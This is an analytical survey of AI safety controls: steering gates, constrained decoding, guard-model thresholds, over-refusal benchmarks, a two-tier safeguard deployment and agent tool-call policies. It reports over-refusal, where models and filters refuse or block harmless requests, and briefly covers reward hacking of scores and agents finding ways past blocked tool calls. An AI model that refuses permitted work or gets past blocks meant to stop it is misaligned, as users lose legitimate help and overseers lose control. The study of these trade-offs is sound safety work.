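Kwon and colleagues call zero a "parameter-free" threshold because it only separates positive similarity from negative. They still tested other values, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much the choice of threshold matters. The last column is calculated from their precision and recall figures.

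| Threshold | Harmful requests steered | Harmless requests steered |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.1 | 96.7% | about 90% |
| 0 | 80.6% | about 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 59.3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0% |

A threshold of zero is clearly the best of the five, but the gate is a classifier that can make errors, and its threshold has to be tuned like any other setting. An operator who wanted to steer 90% of harmful requests would need a threshold between −0.1 and 0, and in that range the share of harmless requests steered falls from nearly all to nearly none. The proportions also suggest that almost nine in ten of the harmless requests were maths problems, which are easy to distinguish from requests for weapons. The 0.6% figure could be much higher for ordinary users' questions about medicines or crime.

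A badly placed threshold can make a selective control act on nearly every request. Kwon and colleagues compared their method, ALTSTEER, with CAST, an earlier gated method. They set CAST's threshold by searching for the value that best separated harmful from harmless examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the CAST gate classified many maths problems as harmful, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.6% to 0.4%, compared with 74.3% under ALTSTEER. CAST failed badly at this threshold, but a search that included maths among the harmless examples might have found a usable one.

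ALTSTEER's gate also detects whether the model already leans towards refusing, so it is likely to miss harmful requests that the model would answer. ALTSTEER did not make Llama refuse more often on any of the four harmful datasets, but it did change the quality of the refusals. The share of answers with a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, while the share whose alternative leaked harmful information rose from about 2% to about 13%. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the operator, and a different threshold or strength would change it.

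Zhu and Zhu's comparison across strengths is reasonable evidence that selective control sometimes moves the frontier outwards. The critic is also right that better methods make full reporting harder, because every detector adds a setting. Kwon and colleagues tested five thresholds and, separately, nine combinations of steering strengths, and testing every threshold with every combination would take 45 runs per model. But their threshold test recorded only which requests the gate caught, and their strength test covered only answers to harmful requests. Neither test measured how accuracy and over-refusal change with each extra safe answer, so they can't show whether ALTSTEER has a better frontier than CAST or just a better-placed threshold.

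## Constraining the words a model may write

Unlike steering, a decoding control changes only the probabilities from which the system chooses each token. Researchers can therefore calculate the least disturbance a rule can cause and tell how much of a method's disturbance was avoidable.

A hard constraint rules out some continuations completely. An operator might ban a list of slurs, or require every answer to be valid JSON, a format that other software can read. A soft constraint adds a weighted score to each token's log-probability:

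$$\log p_w(z) = \log p(z) + w\,s(z) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $s(z)$ is the score of token $z$, $w$ is the weight, and the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The score might come from a toxicity classifier or from the difference between two sets of predictions, as in DoLa and other contrastive methods.

### The least a hard constraint can cost

Let $p$ be the model's distribution over complete texts and $C$ the set of texts that obey the rule. Without control, the model obeys the rule with probability $P(C)$. Conditioning the model on $C$ means removing the forbidden texts and scaling up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so that $p(y \mid C) = p(y)/P(C)$ for each permitted text $y$.

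Now take any controlled distribution $q$ that produces only permitted texts. Its divergence from the original model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{y \in C} q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y \mid C)\,P(C)} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid C)\big) - \log P(C).$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only if $q$ is the conditioned distribution. The least possible divergence is therefore $-\log P(C)$, and only conditioning achieves it. (This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one used above for steering, since $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is infinite once $q$ rules out anything that $p$ allows.)

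If 25% of the model's answers already satisfy the rule, the minimum is $-\ln 0.25 = 1.39$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If only 1% do, the minimum is 4.61 nats. Banning slurs barely changes a model that uses a slur in one of every thousand answers, because the minimum is then 0.001 nats.

An operator can reach the minimum by generating whole texts until one obeys the rule and discarding the rest. This takes $1/P(C)$ attempts on average, so four in the first case and 100 in the second. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, looked for faster ways to approximate the conditioned distribution. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science (P ≠ NP), there are models and easily checked rules for which no efficient token-by-token generator matches that distribution exactly.

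### Why masking can cost more than the minimum

Making 100 attempts per answer is impractical for most systems, so they mask tokens instead. At each step, the control assigns zero probability to every token that would make a valid text impossible, then rescales the remaining probabilities. The text always obeys the rule, as long as generation doesn't stop early. But masking checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one.

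*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule for the next token $v$ after a partial text $x$:

$$p(v \mid x, C) = p(v \mid x)\,\frac{h(xv)}{h(x)},$$

where $h$ is the probability that the model will end up obeying the rule if it continues normally. Masking is exact only if $h$ is the same for every permitted token.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate the distortion with strings of five binary digits. The model gives all 32 strings equal probability. The rule permits 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so conditioning gives each of them a probability of 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and when it is, every later digit must also be 0, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2. The minimum divergence is $\ln(32/17) = 0.63$ nats, and masking produces a divergence of 1.39 nats.

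A banned word can have the same effect. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies to rude users start with "You are an absolute", that 99% of those continue with a banned insult, and that the model never uses the insult elsewhere. Conditioning would cut these openings to about 0.1% of replies, because they nearly always break the rule. Masking leaves them at 10% and makes the model choose a different word to follow them, which may well be another insult.

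Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, add up the damage step by step. If $\alpha_t$ is the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step $t$, the divergence caused by masking is the average, over masked texts, of

$$\sum_t \log \frac{1}{\alpha_t}.$$

Masking also multiplies the probability of each permitted text by the product of $1/\alpha_t$ over its tokens. This product is largest for texts in which the model was most likely to break the rule at some point.

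Some of this distortion can be removed with little computation. Özgü and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate $h$ from information that masking software already tracks. On 14 sets of grammar rules for logical formulas, with Mistral-7B, the average divergence between the conditioned distribution and the method's output fell from 0.165 nats under masking to 0.038. Generation was also slightly faster. On database queries, the classifier helped in three of four cases. Both methods obey the rules by construction, so comparing only their trust scores would have shown no difference between them.

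Accuracy can fall much more visibly. Reddy and colleagues gave maths problems from GSM8K to a model with one billion parameters and required answers in JSON. With masking, the model answered 15.2% of them correctly. When it first wrote a free draft, and the system added that draft to the prompt for a masked final answer, accuracy was 39.0%. In one example, the masked model solved $3(2x-1) = 81$ as 27, which is the value of $2x-1$, an intermediate step, when the correct answer is 14.

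Reddy and colleagues attribute the improvement to the draft making the required format more probable, so the mask has less to change. But a draft also gives the model space to work out the answer, which would help even if the format did not hurt performance. Both effects probably contribute to the improvement. The draft also takes extra time to generate.

### The ideal frontier for a soft constraint

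A soft constraint also has a gentlest possible form. Let $s(y)$ be the score of a complete text, and let

$$q_w(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{w s(y)}}{Z_w},$$

where $Z_w$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $w$ is positive. For any other distribution $q$, writing out the divergence from $q_w$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_w) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - w\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \log Z_w \ge 0,$$

and therefore

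$$\mathbb{E}_q[s] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log Z_w}{w}.$$

Only $q_w$ reaches this limit, so no other distribution with the same divergence has as high an expected score. Raising $w$ from zero therefore traces an ideal Pareto frontier between expected score and divergence. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves the matching result that $q_w$ has the least divergence for its expected score.

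Suppose the score is 1 for texts that obey a rule and 0 for others, and the model obeys it 25% of the time without a control. The ideal frontier then includes these points:

| Weight $w$ | Texts that obey the rule | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 48% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 95% | 1.12 |
| No limit | 100% | 1.39 |

The hard constraint is at the end of the curve, where the last five points of compliance add more than twice as much divergence as the first 23.

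Real decoders usually fall short of this frontier. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that choosing even one token from $q_w$ exactly requires summing over every possible continuation. Practical decoders score the unfinished text instead, which makes them short-sighted in the same way as masking. Generating several complete answers and keeping the highest-scoring one avoids this problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ideal frontier for a safety task and a summarisation task, and finds that this simple method came close to it, while two reinforcement-learning methods, which retrain the model, did considerably worse.

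### Divergence is not loss of usefulness

Divergence doesn't measure how much a change matters to users. If a control raises the share of answers with a dangerous drug dose from 1% to 5% and leaves everything else in proportion, the divergence is only 0.04 nats. Banning a harmless greeting that starts three quarters of the answers produces a divergence of at least 1.39 nats.

A large divergence can even be an improvement. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) considers a constraint that the true distribution of texts always obeys. Conditioning the model on such a constraint brings it closer to the true distribution by exactly $-\log P(C)$. So if every good answer to a request is valid JSON, the constraint in the first case above brings the model 1.39 nats closer to the distribution of good answers.

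The score, like the signals behind other controls, only approximates what the operator wants. Khalaf and colleagues show that as a control optimises the score more strongly, real quality can rise and then fall while the score keeps rising. Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that the gap between the results of optimising the imperfect score and optimising the true one grows with the score's errors and with the strength of the optimisation. An operator who looks only at the score-divergence frontier would not see the fall in real quality.

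### Requiring one kind of descriptor or two

In an experiment on gender stereotypes, Mahesh (2025), *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, measured compliance and fluency under a looser and a stricter hard constraint. Models completed sentences such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words, for twenty occupations. Mahesh listed ten agentic descriptors, such as "confident", which stereotypes associate with men, and ten communal ones, such as "caring", which stereotypes associate with women. A sentence counted as balanced if it contained at least one descriptor from each list.

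The decoding control was Ctrl-G, applied to GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. Ctrl-G uses a simpler second model to estimate the chance that a text will end up obeying the rule, which should avoid much of the distortion from plain masking. One version required a descriptor of either kind and the other required both, with 10,000 sentences from each. Mahesh also tried three alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B:

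- Supervised fine-tuning, on 750 balanced example sentences.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse sentences.
- Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains classifiers to find gender information in the model's activations and removes it.

| Method | Balanced sentences | Mean perplexity | Different pairs of descriptors, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
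| Ctrl-G, either kind | 0% | 20.31 | 0 |
| Ctrl-G, both kinds | 100% | 29.53 | 13 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.9% | 67.77 | 100 |
| DPO | 4.5% | 76.77 | 24 |
| INLP | 0.1% | 33.57 | 4 |

Requiring both kinds of descriptor raised perplexity by 45%. A paper that reported only the stricter rule would have shown perfect compliance and lower perplexity than any of the alternatives, but not this increase. Results for two rules still leave much of the trade-off curve unknown. A soft constraint that favoured a second descriptor without requiring it might have balanced most sentences with a smaller increase. The uncontrolled baselines came from GPT-4o and two Llama models, so the looser rule's effect on GPT-2 Large's perplexity is also unknown.

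The perplexities come from GPT-2 Large, which also wrote the Ctrl-G sentences. Ctrl-G used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sentences at each step, and Mahesh then ranked the results by probability. This procedure selects for something very close to low perplexity, so the Ctrl-G sentences' lower perplexity is weak evidence that they are better written than the Llama sentences. Uncontrolled text from the much more capable Llama-3.3-70B had the worst perplexity of all, 110.91.

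The comparison between the two Ctrl-G rules is sounder, because the writer, scorer and search method are the same. It shows that the stricter rule produced less predictable sentences, but it is harder to tell whether they were less fluent. A second descriptor adds information, so "bold and caring" is harder to predict than "bold" even if both read well. Ctrl-G also used only 13 of the 100 possible pairs and kept reusing phrases such as "confident and caring". A per-sentence score can't detect this repetition. Human ratings of a few hundred sentences from each rule would be a better test of fluency.

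The stricter Ctrl-G rule dominates supervised fine-tuning on compliance and perplexity, but neither dominates when variety is also counted. Fine-tuning's variety is less impressive than it looks, because a program filled the training sentences with words from the same two lists. DPO failed, but Mahesh tested only one configuration, with a quarter of the learning rate he used for fine-tuning. That is too little evidence for his conclusion that preference training can't teach a rule requiring both kinds of word.

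### Sweeping the weight

*Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) varies the weight of a soft constraint and reports quality at each value. The constraint uses a toxicity classifier to score the most likely next tokens and lowers the log-probability of those the user would probably find offensive. The trust score measures how much closer the constraint brings the answer's toxicity profile to that of the answer the user liked best.

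Across eight weights, this improvement peaked at 33.6% with a weight of 10,000. At 15,000 the improvement was smaller and perplexity rose from 2.6 to 7.5, so this setting is dominated. (The weights are presumably so large because the classifier scores ordinary text near zero.) The main comparison of seven methods reports the result at the peak, and only the sweep shows how close that setting is to a steep loss of fluency. These perplexities aren't comparable with Mahesh's because the texts and the models behind them differ.

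A little control can also improve fluency. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, studied diffusion language models, which start with a blank text and fill in its tokens over many steps. Their control strengthens the prompt's influence by adding a weighted difference between predictions made with and without the prompt. Perplexity was lowest at a weight of 0.5, and at a weight of 4 it was between 3.6 and 11.2 times as high. Each of the 13 tasks included prompts that needed the control, prompts that succeeded without it, and prompts that it harmed, so even a full curve of averages doesn't show which prompts do worse.

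The best weight also depends on the kind of answer. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) used a similar control to improve accuracy and found that multiple-choice scores peaked at a weight of about 0.5, while written answers needed a weight of 0.2 to 0.3.

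## Moving the threshold of a safety filter

Steering and constrained decoding change what a model writes, while a guard model only blocks requests or answers whose harm score reaches a threshold. Testing many thresholds therefore takes little compute. Once researchers have saved the guard's scores and the model's unfiltered answers, they can calculate the result of any threshold without running either model again, whereas each new steering strength requires a new set of answers.

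### From scores to a curve

Let $s$ be the guard's score for a text, often the probability it gives to the label "harmful", and let $\tau$ be the threshold. The system blocks the text if $s \ge \tau$, so a lower threshold makes a stricter filter. Two rates describe the outcome:

$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{harmful}), \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{harmless}).$$

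The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

Suppose five harmful requests score 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five harmless ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.75 blocks three harmful requests and no harmless ones. A threshold of 0.55 blocks four harmful requests and one harmless one, and 0.35 blocks all five harmful requests and two harmless ones. Because the scores overlap, over-refusal rises as the filter catches more harmful requests.

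Plotting the TPR against the FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Both rates are 0 at one end, where the filter blocks nothing, and 1 at the other, where it blocks everything. If the trust score is the share of harmful requests blocked and utility is the share of harmless requests let through, the ROC curve is the filter's set of operating points with one axis reversed. Changing the threshold only moves the filter along this curve, so improving the curve requires a guard whose scores better separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

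### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Neither rate depends on how common harmful requests are, but the mix of requests that end up blocked does. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. It blocks 95 of the 100 harmful requests and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 16% of the blocked requests are harmful:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16.$$

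For half of the blocks to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to just under 1%.

The base rate also affects which threshold an operator should choose. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, and suppose that missing a harmful request is $c$ times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The expected loss is lowest where the slope of the ROC curve is

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi c}.$$

With $\pi = 1\%$ and $c = 100$, the slope is about 1, so a stricter threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false positives adds at least one percentage point of detection. If only 0.01% of requests are harmful, each extra point of false positives would have to add about 100 points of detection, so the best threshold is much looser.

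Researchers often compare guards by a single number that hides all of this. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, compare about 30 guards by their F1 score on each test set. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and missed harmful requests, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

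On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, a guard that catches 80 harmful requests and blocks no harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.89. A guard that catches all 100 harmful requests and blocks 25 harmless ones has the same score. If harmful requests make up 1% of traffic, the second guard's F1 score falls to 0.07, while the first guard's stays at 0.89. WildGuard and the new guard that Islam and colleagues propose score 88.9 and 88.87 out of 100 on the same test set, but those scores don't show whether the two make the same kinds of mistakes.

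### XSTest and ordinary traffic

XSTest, the over-refusal test that Si and colleagues used, contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts, such as "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?", mention things associated with harm. A filter can do well on both sets only if it distinguishes what the user is asking for, because a filter that reacts to alarming words will block both kinds of prompt and one that blocks nothing will let both through.

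Testing a model on safe prompts can reveal damage that tests with harmful prompts miss. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) retrained a model to refuse requests for political manipulation. The model's average rate of unsafe responses on three broader benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals of safe prompts on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

But the XSTest rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will be refused, because its prompts are designed to cause mistakes. Suppose 2% of the harmless requests an operator receives are as confusing as XSTest prompts, and a filter blocks 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The filter's over-refusal rate would be 10% on XSTest and about 0.3% in actual use.

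The gap also differs between filters, so there is no standard correction. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested two open guard models on hard harmless prompts and on harmless prompts they class as ordinary. The differences they report between harmful and harmless block rates imply that WildGuard blocked 78% of the hard prompts and 13% of the ordinary ones, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 10% and 1%. Both sets come from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts generated to seem toxic, so even the "ordinary" rates may be higher than those in everyday traffic.

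Models with similar over-refusal rates can also differ in how consistently they refuse. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested models on about 10,000 prompts, grouped into harmless requests and their paraphrases. Mistral 7B refused 499 of them and Qwen 3 8B refused 500. By the paper's measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals strongly contradicted its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure uses each model's own token probabilities, so comparisons between models are rough, and the similarity test for paraphrases was fairly loose. Still, having a request refused in one wording but accepted in another is a different problem for users from having a whole topic refused.

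### A threshold study at matched refusal budgets

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports a threshold sweep for a complete system. The system puts Jev, a model that returns a probability for a judgement the developer specifies, in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The 970 test prompts were all of XSTest plus 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset.

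They compared two designs. One blocks every request that scores above a single threshold. The other blocks requests that score above an upper threshold and passes those that score below a lower one. For requests that score in between, the model answers and Jev scores the answer against a third threshold.

*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026), a paper on models that also accept images, attributes over-refusal to guards that judge only the request. There is a good argument for checking answers, because a model may respond to a risky request with a warning or a refusal of its own, and blocking that response prevents no harm.

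The table gives the results as percentages. "Answered" means that an answer reached the user, so lower is better in every column.

| Filter | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | All harmful prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 73.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Single threshold, 0.90 | 21.0 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Single threshold, 0.765 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0 |
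| Single threshold, 0.50 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Tiers at 0.30 and 0.90, answers at 0.50 | 18.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Tiers at 0.60 and 0.80, answers at 0.45 | 12.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Cognetti and Krishnamachari present the 0.90 row as their tiered filter with the answer check switched off, which is equivalent to a single threshold of 0.90. Compared with no filter, this setting prevented 480 answers to harmful prompts and refused one more safe prompt. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 prevented another 30 answers and refused another 23 safe prompts. A paper that reported only the 0.50 setting would have shown a ninefold rise in refusals of safe prompts, and readers would not have known that a threshold of 0.90 gave most of the benefit with almost no extra refusals.

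Results on AdvBench may understate the trade-off. AdvBench's requests had an average harm score of 0.98, so the filter catches nearly all of them at any reasonable threshold. The average was 0.87 for XSTest's unsafe prompts and 0.14 for its safe ones. On XSTest's unsafe prompts alone, a threshold of 0.90 let through almost three times as many as a threshold of 0.50.

The test's high share of harmful prompts also makes the filter look more precise. At a threshold of 0.50, about 97% of the requests that Jev blocked were harmful, but harmful prompts made up three quarters of the test. If 1% of traffic were harmful and the two error rates stayed the same, only about 9% of blocked requests would be harmful. The true figure would probably be higher, since most harmless traffic is easier to classify than XSTest's harmless prompts.

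At their original settings, neither design dominates the other, because the single threshold of 0.50 answers fewer harmful prompts and the tiers refuse fewer safe ones. Cognetti and Krishnamachari therefore limited the share of safe prompts that a filter may refuse, tuned each design within that limit, and compared how many harmful prompts each still answered. With a limit of 4%, the single threshold answered 4.6% of harmful prompts, which is better than the original tiers (5.6%) but worse than the retuned tiers (3.9%). With a limit of 10%, the single threshold answered 2.4% and the retuned tiers answered 2.1%.

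The tiers' remaining advantage is five harmful prompts out of 720 at the 4% budget and two at the 10% budget. The tiered design also had far more chances to fit the test by luck, because the joint sweep varied all three thresholds in steps of 0.01. It covered roughly half a million combinations, compared with about a hundred settings for a single threshold at the same spacing.

That sweep found a wide region of good settings. The best setting raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts, from 0.935 at the original tiers to 0.951. It cut answers to harmful prompts from 40 to 27 and reviews from 79 to 28, and left refusals of safe prompts at ten. But the best single threshold scored 0.949, so most of the improvement came from choosing better thresholds and very little from the extra stage.

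As a check, the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, capping refusals of safe prompts at 10%, and tested them on the other 40%. On the test prompts, both designs refused 14.0% of safe prompts and answered 2.8% of harmful ones. The selected tiered filter never reviewed an answer, so it worked as a single threshold.

The overshoot may be chance, because the held-out set had only 100 safe prompts and a 95% interval around 14% runs from about 8% to 22%. Tuning up to a limit also tends to produce a setting that violates the limit on new data, as happened with Raj's accuracy budgets. An operator would need about 9,500 harmless requests to measure an FPR of 1% to within 0.2 points. Methods that choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee have to include a margin for this error.

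Cognetti and Krishnamachari acknowledge several weaknesses. They used one small target model and a single split, and they counted reviews without measuring delay. Their main outcome is whether an answer arrived, not whether it did harm. When one of them read 40 answers to harmful prompts, six were safe. At the original settings, the answer check also blocked almost as many answers to safe prompts (six) as to harmful ones (seven), perhaps partly because Jev saw the answer without the question.

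### Blocks by the filter and refusals by the model

A system with a filter can decline a request in two ways, since the filter may block it or the model may refuse it. Published safety scores usually add these together and credit the filter with the total. Zhang and colleagues separated them. A blocked request never reaches the model, so the two counts can't overlap, and researchers can recover both from saved responses. The guard's share is

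$$\frac{\text{guard blocks}}{\text{guard blocks} + \text{model refusals}}.$$

They ran WildGuard with two open models on 100 harmful prompts per test, in three settings that differed in what the guard received.

| What the guard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input without the harmful content | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The text as the user sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
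| A plain version of the request, supplied by the researchers | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% is a product of the test's design, because no deployed guard would have the plain version. A separate comparison on one model shows that very different guards can produce similar refusal totals. Two systems declined 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests, but the first system's guard had blocked 99 of them and the second's had blocked none.

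Zhang and colleagues point out that a system can be safe even when its guard contributes nothing, because the model may refuse on its own. A good safety result for the whole system can therefore mislead an operator who buys the guard and puts it in front of a less cautious model.

The share also doesn't measure how much harm a filter prevents, since the filter may block requests that the model would have refused anyway. In the Jev results, at a threshold of 0.50, the filter blocked 698 harmful prompts and the model refused another five, which gives the filter a 99% share. Without the filter, the model refused 193. So the filter reduced the number of answers by 510, and its other 188 blocks made no difference. A frontier for a filter therefore needs a no-filter point measured on the same model.

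### One model at two safeguard levels

Some companies now sell different operating points as different products. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of security organisations as Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which followed in September 2026, also share the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 has extra filters for high-risk biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users.

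The ROC curve helps explain why vetting is useful. If a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack send the same question, no threshold on the text can separate them. Vetting adds information about the person. It should also lower the share of harmful requests from people who pass, which makes a looser threshold better for them.

For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1's filter works in two stages. A small classifier reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Running the small classifier first saves compute. If the second stage used a tenth as much compute as an answer and ran on 5% of requests, it would add only 0.5% to the average compute per request.

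Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives Fable 5.1's base price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but doesn't separate the cost of the filters from that of the model. A guard's design can greatly affect its cost. Islam and colleagues replaced written reasoning with internal representations, which made their guard 19 times as fast as the one it learned from when handling one request at a time.

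On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a blocked request goes to a less capable Claude model, so a false positive does less harm. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests, and that the main model would answer 95% of those well and the substitute 90%. The filter then lowers the share of harmless requests answered well by 0.25 percentage points, compared with 4.75 points if the user gets no answer. But when Anthropic audited the complete system in about 720 simulated investigations, switching models caused minor regressions on several measures of behaviour because the substitutes were less well aligned.

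Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many that were almost certainly harmless. It argues that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. That is a fair defence of a very strict setting, since the alternative was no access at all. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained filter cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The company says it verified that the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests, but it doesn't give detection rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate filter rather than a looser threshold.

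The evidence is better for cybersecurity. MacRumors (2026) reported that Anthropic expected about 60% fewer false positives for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's filter also caught essentially all the harmful examples and resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's. This suggests that the frontier moved outwards, although a test on which a filter scores nearly 100% can't show small losses. Some of the reduction in blocks may also come from a rule change, because Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

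The system card and the biology announcement also use "false positive" differently. The system card defines it as a use that the filter isn't meant to block, and separately describes a safety margin of harmless or borderline uses that the company blocks out of caution. The biology announcement counts very low-risk requests inside that margin as false positives. Improvements may also be temporary. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it said the classifier would flag more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging.

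The system card does give over-refusal rates, as percentages, for two configurations of each model: the bare model on Anthropic's programming interface (API), and the model on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, API → website | Harmless requests refused, API → website |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 → 99.53 | 0 → 0.34 |
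| Fable 5 | 96.94 → 99.54 | 0.01 → 0.59 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 → 98.54 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 → 99.20 | 0.59 → 1.54 |

The ranking of the four models differs even between two operating points. On the API, Fable 5.1 has the lowest safety score. On the website, it dominates Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and it matches Fable 5 on safety, within the margin of error, while refusing fewer harmless requests.

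Anthropic ran these tests without the additional production filters, so the 0.34% excludes the component most likely to block a harmless question about biology or computer security. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's filters trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers the filters in use, but it counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones.

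## Tightening the policy on an agent's tool calls

A filter on a chatbot checks one request and perhaps one answer. An agent may make dozens of tool calls in a single task, and a tool policy checks every one, so it has many more chances to block something the user needed.

### How a policy layer works

A model proposes a tool call, such as a command to delete a file, and ordinary software carries it out. A policy layer intercepts the call before the software runs it. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) describes a layer that can allow the call, deny it, hold it until a person approves it, or change it, for example by removing a password from the tool's output. When the layer denies a call, it returns the reason and a suggested fix.

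The simplest rules list the tools that an agent may use. Others restrict a tool's arguments, for example by letting the agent write files only inside the project folder. Rules can also set budgets, such as ten shell commands a minute, or depend on earlier events. For example, *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) lets a customer-service agent exchange an order only after the customer has confirmed that exact exchange.

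### How wrong blocks add up

Suppose that the layer wrongly blocks a share $f$ of legitimate calls, that a task needs $n$ of them, and that any block ends the task. If the errors are independent, the share of tasks that survive is

$$(1-f)^n.$$

If the layer wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate calls ($f = 2\%$), a task that needs 20 calls ($n = 20$) avoids a wrongful block with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$, so the layer makes about a third of tasks fail. When a task needs 100 calls, the layer lets only 13% of tasks finish.

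Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a deployed system that checks the actions of Claude Code, its programming agent. A fast first stage flags suspicious calls, and a slower second stage rechecks them. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for Anthropic's error rates.

| Stages used | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous calls missed | 20-call tasks with no wrong block | 100-call tasks with no wrong block |
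|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 17% | 0.01% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 92% | 67% |

The stricter setting misses fewer dangerous calls, but it would make long tasks impossible if each block were final. (The miss rates come from only 52 real examples, so they are rough.)

Independence is a strong assumption. If the wrong blocks all fall on one task in fifty, 98% of tasks are unaffected at the same 2% error rate. If no task has more than one, only 60% are unaffected. Fixed rules tend to repeat the same mistake, so their errors often cluster. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn written policies into rules. One rule required customers to authenticate before the agent used any tool, but it also blocked the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no task could have proceeded. Another rule blocked 95.9% of the calls it covered in tasks that had succeeded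 without it.

The agent's ability to recover from wrong blocks changes the calculation more. If it finds another way past a share $r$ of them, the survival rate becomes $(1 - f(1-r))^n$. With $r = 0.9$, 96% of the 20-call tasks survive instead of 67%. Anthropic's system relies on such recovery. It returns each denial to the model with an instruction to look for a safer approach, and the company says a wrong block usually leads to a single retry.

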